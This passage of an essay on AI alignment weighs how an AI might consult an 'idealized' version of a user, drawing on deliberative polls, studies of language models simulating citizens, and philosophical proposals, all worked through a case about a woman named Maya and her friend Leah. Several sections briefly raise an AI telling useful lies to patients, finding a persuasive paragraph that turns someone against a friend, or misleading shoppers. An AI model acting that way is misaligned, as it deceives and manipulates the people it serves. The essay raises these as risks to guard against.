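Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, comes closer to an idealization procedure. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts. Then they repeat the survey. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

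In 2017, South Korea used this method to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among participants who took a side, 57.0 per cent wanted construction to resume before they received any information, 59.3 per cent after presentations and study materials, and 59.2 per cent after a three-day session.

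These percentages make deliberation seem to have had almost no effect because they leave out the undecided. According to the organizing committee's published results, about 36 per cent of the 471 participants were undecided at the start and 3 per cent at the end. Roughly a third of the panel made up their minds, and they divided in much the same proportions as everyone else. An AI that predicted only the balance of informed opinion could therefore have got it right by copying the balance before deliberation.

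The poll can't show whether the undecided learned facts they needed or came to care more about safety, jobs or the climate. Someone could move towards resuming construction because she learns that the reactors are safer than she thought, or because the risk now matters less to her, and she would give the same answer to the main question in both cases.

In 2019, America in One Room brought together just over 500 American voters to discuss immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) examine five questions about the other party's supporters, such as whether those supporters think clearly. Average hostility fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It fell by 0.37 among Republicans, 0.26 among independents and 0.07 among Democrats. Participants may have corrected a false picture of their opponents or become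 more sympathetic to them, and meeting them could easily do both.

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues report that about a year after the event, participants differed from a control group in how they intended to vote and in how they actually voted. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that deliberation had made participants more engaged with politics. This is evidence that the weekend had lasting consequences, but not that each change of opinion survived. If deliberation did increase engagement, it may have had a lasting effect on what participants cared about as well as on what they knew.

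Different ways of informing people can move average opinion in similar directions but affect disagreement differently. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six language models. Most discussed proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, while a control group talked about travel. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average. Across 65 proposals, changes in average opinion among those who discussed the proposals were positively associated with the changes in the polls, while the travel conversations showed no such association.

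However, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and did not shrink detectably in the conversations with AI. The spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose after the conversations, although the rise did not differ significantly from the control group's. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar changes in opinion may arise in very different ways. Their experiment measured attitudes to proposals, so it can't distinguish corrected beliefs from changed values either. But the results give designers a reason to specify how an evaluator becomes informed as well as what it learns.

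### Can language models predict what people would conclude?

Researchers can also use deliberative polls to test whether an AI could predict an idealized evaluator's verdict. They can give language models the participants' profiles and the same kind of information the participants received, then compare the simulated changes of mind with the real ones.

Wali and Tayyab had five models simulate the participants in America in One Room. Each model received 13 facts about a participant, such as party, age and income, and answered as that person before and after reading balanced briefings. The real participants' hostility to the other party had fallen by 0.21 points. Hostility rose by 0.50 points among GPT-5.1's simulated participants. It fell by between 1.04 and 1.42 points among those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, roughly five to seven times the human change, and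 barely changed among DeepSeek V3's.

Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. The participants simulated by both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile, a larger shift than real participants showed after a weekend spent on politics. This result is hard to interpret as a prediction of how people respond to reasons.

Jang and colleagues tested six models, including some from 2026, on the Shin-Kori poll. They built 498 simulated citizens from the survey records of real respondents and had them read summaries of both sides, then debate in groups of six. At the start, between 29 and 89 per cent of those who took a side wanted to resume construction, depending on the model, compared with 57 per cent of the real panel. By the end, a majority favoured stopping it with every model, though all six models correctly stated the panel's real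 recommendation when asked directly.

Many simulated citizens changed their minds during the debates, which contained reasons and replies, but the results were similar when each one saw only its own earlier remarks. The source of an argument also mattered more than it should. When the researchers labelled an opposing argument as the simulated citizen's own previous statement, between 81 and 93 per cent switched sides. Fewer switched when the same argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no stated source.

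Both tests make the task harder for models in some respects. Real participants talked to experts and to each other for days, while the models read short texts. The models were given only five personal details about each simulated Korean, and the researchers turned off their extended reasoning. An AI that had known someone for years might do much better. On a narrower task, Liang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with real shoppers, and it agreed with the majority about which of two shops' chatbots was better in all ten scenarios. But that task involved a fixed requirement and a few product features, and the shoppers gave ordinary opinions rather than reflective ones.

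None of these tests measures whether a model can predict what a particular person would conclude. For the later stages, Jang and colleagues could compare only the overall percentages, because the committee did not release individual answers. A model could match those percentages perfectly and still be wrong about most individuals if its mistakes cancelled out, so such a match would be little use to Nadia.

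### An adviser who shares your values but disagrees with you

A person may still recognize an evaluator's reasons when its verdict differs from their own. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* is relevant here, although none of its 121 participants in the United States and Britain became better informed. They completed a questionnaire about their values and then read advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a presentation at work.

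For someone who ranked kindness above achievement, the chatbots would answer as follows:

| Advice | Reason | Share of choices, all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Stay home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

The adviser who recommends the party for the sake of reputation is like the idealized Nadia, who agreed with the actual Nadia's first inclination but weighed things differently. The one who recommends staying home out of kindness is more like Lonnie-Plus, who surprises Lonnie but serves an aim he already has. Participants preferred this second adviser, which fits the idea that people can accept an unwelcome verdict if it is based on their own concerns.

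However, the adviser who shared both the participants' values and their expected decision was only 1.9 percentage points more popular than the one who shared only the decision, a difference that could easily be chance. Shared values alone therefore don't explain the result. Participants may have liked hearing an unexpected option defended in terms they accepted.

The researchers also inferred each participant's decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. Someone who values kindness might still have planned to stay home, in which case the adviser who was supposed to disagree with them actually agreed.

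The study can't detect whether people corrected their beliefs or changed their values. It also can't settle whether an alienated adviser lacks authority, because the awestruck chocolate-hater would always choose her chocolate-obsessed self.

Participants' preferences also depended on what the adviser was for. When they chose advisers for new tasks without first seeing the advice, their choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser who shared only their values towards the one who also shared their expected decision. They rejected all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, 27 per cent about drafting a message and 38 per cent about acting on their behalf. In an exploratory analysis, the third of participants with the strongest priorities refused help with drafting 41 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the third with the weakest.

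## How could an idealized evaluator be kept answerable to the actual person?

People with strong priorities may refuse an AI's help because they want more control over what it does in their name. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested giving users such control over an idealized evaluator, either by limiting how far it may differ from the user or by giving the user a say in what it decides.

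We can compare these repairs using one case. Maya has had dinner with her friend Leah every Thursday since they left school. She treasures the friendship because Leah has known her longest and Maya can say anything to her. A new job leaves Maya with one free evening a week, and she asks an AI how to use it. The AI consults a fully informed version of Maya, who would drop Leah and spend Thursdays with her new colleagues.

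The informed Maya knows that Leah repeats some of what Maya tells her in confidence. She has also experienced hundreds of other friendships from the inside, many with wittier and better-read people, and now finds Leah dull. If the actual Maya learned only about the gossip, she would be hurt and would stop telling Leah secrets, but she would still want the dinners. Correcting her beliefs would therefore make her more guarded at dinner, but she would stop going only if her values changed.

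### Stop while the person is still recognizable

The simplest repair is to give the evaluator less information. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments don't apply to accounts that require only what a person is capable of knowing. A designer could add facts and experiences to a model of Maya and stop before the model became someone the actual Maya wouldn't recognize. This repair targets the premise that an evaluator needs experiences or emotional capacities that the user lacks.

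Carlsmith sometimes imagines an advisor of roughly this kind, a ghostly version of himself with unlimited patience that can travel anywhere in space and time and replay events to see how they might have gone. The ghost sees a great deal that he misses, including how real other people's lives are. But it isn't much cleverer than he is, can't alter its own mind and can't understand anything that his brain couldn't. He trusts it more because it is so ordinary. When he imagines the ghost copying itself, experimenting with new kinds of mind and founding a civilization, he is inclined to defer to it at first, but he becomes less confident as the ghosts become harder to understand.

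It is hard to say where a designer should stop idealizing the evaluator. Maya is capable of learning Russian and spending ten years in Moscow, and that might change her more than any fact about Leah would. A series of small additions could also turn the evaluator into a stranger to Maya, as with Christiano's gradually strengthened overseer. The designer can avoid this by comparing each version of the evaluator with the actual Maya, but still has to decide how much difference is too much.

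Limiting information doesn't guarantee that the evaluator judges from Maya's point of view. Norlin thinks people confuse limited information with a personal viewpoint, and full information with a viewpoint everyone would share. A stranger who knew exactly what Maya knows might still not care about Leah.

Maya could learn about the gossip and remain herself, so this evaluator would probably tell her to keep the dinners and share fewer secrets. But she would also remain herself after a month among witty colleagues, which might make Leah seem a little dull. A limit strict enough to rule out that month might also rule out learning about the gossip, if trusting Leah is central to how Maya sees herself.

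### Correct beliefs and hold cares fixed

In the comments under crazy88's post, Yudkowsky suggested correcting a person's beliefs and running the model of their decision again. Because only beliefs change, the evaluator can know any number of facts about Leah while caring about old friends exactly as much as Maya does. If this works, the evaluator never comes to care about anything Maya doesn't.

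The evaluator also needs to know how Maya would feel about each option. Yudkowsky would give it an accurate copy of the original model of her, so it could predict her reactions. It would know that her colleagues' company would delight her and that Leah might come to bore her. But it would treat these feelings as facts about Maya and would not automatically adopt them as its own motives, just as knowing that an addicted Maya would want heroin would not make it want heroin.

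Yudkowsky admits that he has no good idea how to build an evaluator that cares about conscious experiences without having any. He compares the problem to modelling how things get wet without modelling any water. If Rosati is right that we can't grasp some experiences without having the feelings involved, the evaluator may have to feel what Maya might feel, and this may change what it cares about.

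Maya also has no "utility function slot" from which the AI could read her values. Yudkowsky grants that extracting consistent goals from a model of human decisions would take more than changing one part of the model and running it forward. Someone has to decide whether Maya values Leah herself or values having a discreet friend and believes Leah is one. Correcting her belief about the gossip leaves the friendship intact in the first case but may end it in the second.

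Holding people's cares fixed also preserves the ones they would rather lose. Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who wants a co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't. Even if the AI corrected all of Harriet's false beliefs, she might still want this. Maya doesn't wish her feelings were different, so this repair gives a clear answer in her case, which is that she should keep having dinner with Leah but be careful about what she tells her.

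### Let a parliament of possible selves decide

crazy88 and a co-author propose a parliament in which some of Maya's possible selves vote and trade with one another. They say that this avoids three of Sobel's four objections to ideal advisors. Voting combines the views of Maya's selves from different times, which answers his complaint about too many voices. No member has to live several lives in succession, so the two objections about amnesia don't arise. The fourth objection, that an advisor might think Maya better off dead, remains, because a parliament can also contain members used to something much better.

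Yudkowsky calls the parliament the best model anyone has offered for handling many voices, and thinks the only limit on their number is what the hardware can simulate. But someone must allocate the seats and write the rules before the members can vote. Suppose Maya moves away and loses touch with Leah on most of the paths open to her. The designer samples all the paths evenly and appoints 100 members, 70 of whom haven't spoken to Leah in decades. They vote 70 to 30 to end the dinners. But if the 30 care intensely, the 70 hardly care, and the rules allow members to trade votes, the 30 could reverse the result by offering their votes on where Maya should live in exchange for keeping the dinners.

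A commenter asks why a parliament of someone's possible selves should settle conflicts within that person, when nobody accepts a parliament as the final way to compare different people's well-being. A defender could reply that outvoting one of Maya's possible selves does no injustice to a separate person. But the outvoted selves may be the only ones who still care about what the actual Maya cares about.

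Choosing members raises a similar problem. Crazy88 and the co-author warn that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". Few people would object to excluding the mad, but a designer who also excluded everyone who had forgotten Leah would decide the result in advance. The simulations might also have to be so accurate that the designer would have moral responsibilities towards the members.

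Another commenter proposes fixing the criteria in advance and requiring them to be acceptable to the original person. For example, Maya might choose how much weight to give long life, happiness and influence, have the AI score each simulated life, and then pick from the ten best. This would give her more control, but the verdict would depend on the weights she chose at the start, and the parliament's members would no longer have the final say.

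### Let the person choose the procedure

If Maya chose the steps that turned her into the idealized evaluator, she might seem to have no complaint about its verdict. Carlsmith explores this idea by asking what could make one idealization procedure the right one. He considers three answers and finds problems with each: the procedure is right whatever the person thinks of it, it is right because the actual person favours it, or it is right because the idealized person would favour it.

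He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too, and wonders whether his idealized self should have read it. The altruist could regard the book as brainwashing or as revealing a more compelling way to live. After reading it, he would take the second view, but that doesn't show which view is correct.

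A rule against any influence that would work whatever its content would exclude a speaker who could persuade his audience of anything, but it would also count against many ordinary attachments. People often love their home towns and families, but would have loved different ones if they had grown up elsewhere. Maya might have treasured whichever girl sat next to her at school, so the rule would count against her love for Leah. Yet it would permit the novel, which converts people because of its content.

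Carlsmith thinks full information is the most appealing standard that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, because a fully informed person has nothing left to learn about the world. But if we can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts we know now, he sees no reason to expect that more facts would help. A designer who also gives the evaluator empathy, vivid imagination or calm is making a value judgement. It isn't obvious, for example, that Maya judges Leah better on a calm afternoon than at Leah's hospital bedside.

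Using the actual person's attitudes avoids imposing the designer's values, but those attitudes may conflict. Someone might design a different parliament of selves depending on their mood. It is also unclear why a person's views about procedures should outrank their other concerns. For example, Harriet's malice and her wish to be rid of it are both desires, so giving the wish priority requires a further reason.

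People can also be wrong about which procedure they want. Suppose Maya has always said she wants to live as she would choose to with full information, and then learns that this means dropping Leah. She could give up Leah, or decide that full information is a worse guide than she had thought. Carlsmith thinks people can reasonably question a procedure because it would make them give up something they cherish. A designer who held Maya to her original choice would prevent her from reconsidering the procedure for that reason.

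Asking which procedure the idealized person would choose is circular, because we first need to know how to idealize them. We could instead require that the person a procedure produces approve of it, but Carlsmith thinks this test is far too easy to pass. If someone brainwashed Maya into caring only about paperclips, she might well approve of the brainwashing. There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding checks. If ten copies of Maya should review each step for a thousand years, it is hard to say why a hundred copies shouldn't do it for longer.

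Carlsmith allows that many idealization procedures might converge, or at least agree on some things. For example, hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would want him to spend his life eating bricks. But he concludes that even if his hypothetical selves were unanimous, they would have only the authority he chose to give them. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self and the process that produced it.

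One reply to Carlsmith adds that people with settled convictions have more to lose by deferring to a procedure they poorly understand. Maya might therefore defer to her informed self about pensions, where she has no firm views, but not about Leah. This seems sensible, but most users will never have considered which of their hypothetical selves to trust, and an AI may have to act before they consider it.

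The timing of Maya's consent matters too. If she approves the procedure before seeing its verdict, she may unknowingly agree to lose Leah. If she sees the verdict first, she will probably refuse, and the dinners will continue. But seeing it first would also let her reject any procedure that brought unwelcome news, including the news about the gossip.

### Explain the verdict and accept a refusal

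A designer could let Maya judge each verdict instead of the procedure behind it. The AI would explain the evaluator's reasons to her and act only if she agreed. "Galaxy Joe" couldn't get his world of mirrors built this way, because he can't explain its appeal to the actual Carlsmith. Maya couldn't lose the friendship on the evaluator's approval alone, however much the evaluator had changed.

The AI would tell Maya that Leah repeats her secrets, and that Maya would find Leah dull if she had known hundreds of cleverer people. Maya would probably act on the first point and answer the second with Johnston's "So what?" She would still see Leah on Thursdays but stop telling her secrets.

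This protection depends on the explanation informing Maya rather than merely changing her mind. A clever enough evaluator might find the one paragraph that would turn her against Leah, much as the novel turns altruists into egoists. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, warn that an AI judged purely by results would discover useful lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works, which may lead patients to follow it more faithfully. They would make honesty a fixed limit that no benefit could override. The AI could still choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor does. But Maya might react very differently to the gossip if she heard it an hour before Leah's birthday dinner.

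Users can also veto good advice. The shoppers in the RLHS experiment rated a misleading chatbot about as highly as a better one until they found out what they had bought. Maya might refuse to believe that Leah gossips and go on confiding in her.

A veto suits rare and personal decisions, such as whether to end a friendship. It works less well for the thousands of small choices an assistant might make each week, because nobody would read that many explanations. It also means giving up sound conclusions that the user can't follow, such as a verdict on a bridge that depends on the combined work of 111,000 copies of one person.

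### Limit the evaluator's approval or replace it

*Constructive Alignment* treats approval as one of several limits on what an AI may do. The AI tries to improve an estimate of a person's well-being over a trajectory, τ, which includes the AI's actions and how the world and the person's beliefs and preferences change up to time *T*. One limit, reflective endorsement, uses this measure:

> J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

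Here θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of the trajectory, and D_refl is how dissatisfied the person would then be with what happened. The AI must keep D_refl within a tolerance, ε_refl, so it can't please Maya tonight in a way she will regret later.

But the AI may have helped to produce the preferences used to evaluate it. Suppose we measure dissatisfaction from 0 to 10 and set the tolerance at 2. An AI fills Maya's Thursdays with her colleagues' parties, and after five years she no longer misses Leah. Her dissatisfaction is then 1, so the AI passes, although by her present preferences it would be 9. If the AI had protected her dinners with Leah, Maya would still treasure Leah after five years and might again score 1. The constraint permits both outcomes, even though Maya as she is now would hate the first. *Constructive Alignment* mentions requiring endorsement over a period instead,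 which would help if the period began before Maya's feelings changed.

Its limit on influence offers more protection. The limit applies to the gap between a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The AI must keep this gap below a maximum at every step and keep the sum of the gaps within a budget. Suppose Maya's attachment to Leah would stay at 0.8 without the AI but falls by 0.05 a month with it. The monthly gaps of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on add up to 0.75 after five months and 1.05 after six. A budget of 1 would rule out a sixth month of this decline, even if Maya would eventually have been glad to lose Leah.

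Another limit is that the AI must not, on average, worsen the factual errors that shape a person's preferences. An AI could meet this limit while saying nothing about the gossip. A designer must also choose the baseline, budget and tolerances, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that these choices reflect value judgements.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an AI with standards suited to its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, rather than with preferences. They think informed preferences can guide an AI only until a person's values change. They are also wary of treating a person's past, present and future selves as separate parties whose preferences should be combined, since this ignores the practical unity of a person's life, and the same objection applies to the parliament.

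A good human assistant who heard that Leah was repeating Maya's secrets would presumably mention it and then book the table. We can reach this verdict without asking what a fully informed Maya would approve of. But people may disagree about what makes a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards. If this means asking what people *would* agree to with better information, we are relying on idealization again. If it means their actual agreement, Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values could use the process to give those values official approval.

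*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a theory based on preferences can't say what counts as "full information" without borrowing a standard from outside the theory. It proposes "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold, much as grammar restricts how sentences are formed without dictating what anyone says. In one existing system, a language model interviews people about hard choices and records what they pay attention to when making them. Maya might answer that, with Leah, she notices whether she can talk without trying to impress anyone. That answer would help an AI distinguish her affection from habit or a fear of being alone.

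Thick models can also include a test for whether a change in values is an improvement. A new value might correct an error or omission in an old one, or resolve a conflict between two others. For example, respect for a listener can explain when honesty should give way to tact. Finding Leah dull would not correct anything in Maya's reasons for loving her, so it would not count as an improvement.

The test is less clear for the blunt person. Her empathetic advisor would say that empathy corrects an omission, while she would say that nothing was missing. Edelman and colleagues want to judge improvement from the valuer's own perspective, but here the valuer has one perspective before the change and another after it. They also say that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

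Kazeev and Phan require the AI to be accurate, honest and lawful, whatever anyone prefers. Within these limits, it should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. It may refuse a task that it can't do within them. Even if, under CEV, an idealized humanity approved of lying to people for their own good, the honesty requirement would forbid it.

In Maya's case, the AI could not invent an insult from Leah or give a falsely flattering account of her to keep Maya happy. But the floor doesn't settle whether Maya should keep the friendship. Kazeev and Phan leave the choice of goals to the user when no external standard determines it. They suggest judging relationship advice by whether it repairs the relationship. That measure would favour Leah, but only because it assumes the friendship is worth repairing.

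Critics may object that the floor reflects a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it has an external test, such as whether a claim is true or a plan works. Their reply is convincing for accuracy but less so for competence, because someone must first decide what the plan is supposed to achieve.

### When the treasured friendship is the mistake

Most of these repairs would probably save Maya's friendship, which seems right because she would still treasure it after learning about the gossip. Suppose instead that Leah has spent years falsely telling Maya that her other friends dislike her. Maya believed this and stopped seeing them, and she now depends on Leah so completely that she would forgive Leah if she learned the truth. The fully informed Maya would end the friendship, and many outsiders would agree with her.

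| Repair | If Leah gossips | If Leah has isolated Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Less information | Probably keep the friendship | Keep it, if the full truth would change Maya too much |
| Corrected beliefs, fixed cares | Keep it, but share fewer secrets | Keep it, but contact the old friends |
| Parliament of selves | Depends on seats and trading | End it, if enough members escaped Leah's influence |
| Procedure chosen by Maya | Keep it, if she sees the verdict first | Keep it, if she sees the verdict first |
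| Explanation and veto | Keep it | Keep it, unless the explanation changes her mind |
| Limit on the AI's influence | Keep it | Keep it, if the baseline includes Leah's influence |
| Role standards or a fixed floor | Be honest about Leah and let Maya decide | Be honest about Leah and let Maya decide |
| Thick models of value | Keep it | Possibly end it, if her devotion rests on an error |

The parliament was unreliable in the first case because many of its members no longer cared about Leah. In the second case, the same detachment lets them recognize what Leah has done. The closer an evaluator stays to the actual Maya, the more of her mistakes it is likely to share. Correcting her beliefs is supposed to avoid this trade-off, but it removes only her false beliefs about her old friends and leaves the devotion those beliefs helped create.

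*Constructive Alignment* notes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. In such cases, intervening may be necessary to protect the person's agency. But the designer then has to decide which attachments justify intervention, and Maya would dispute the decision.

An AI could also tell Maya the truth and suggest lunch with one of the friends she lost. If she later decided to leave Leah, the actual Maya would have made that choice, and the AI would not have acted on her informed self's verdict. A strict limit on influence might still forbid the suggestion, because the lunch could change what she cares about.
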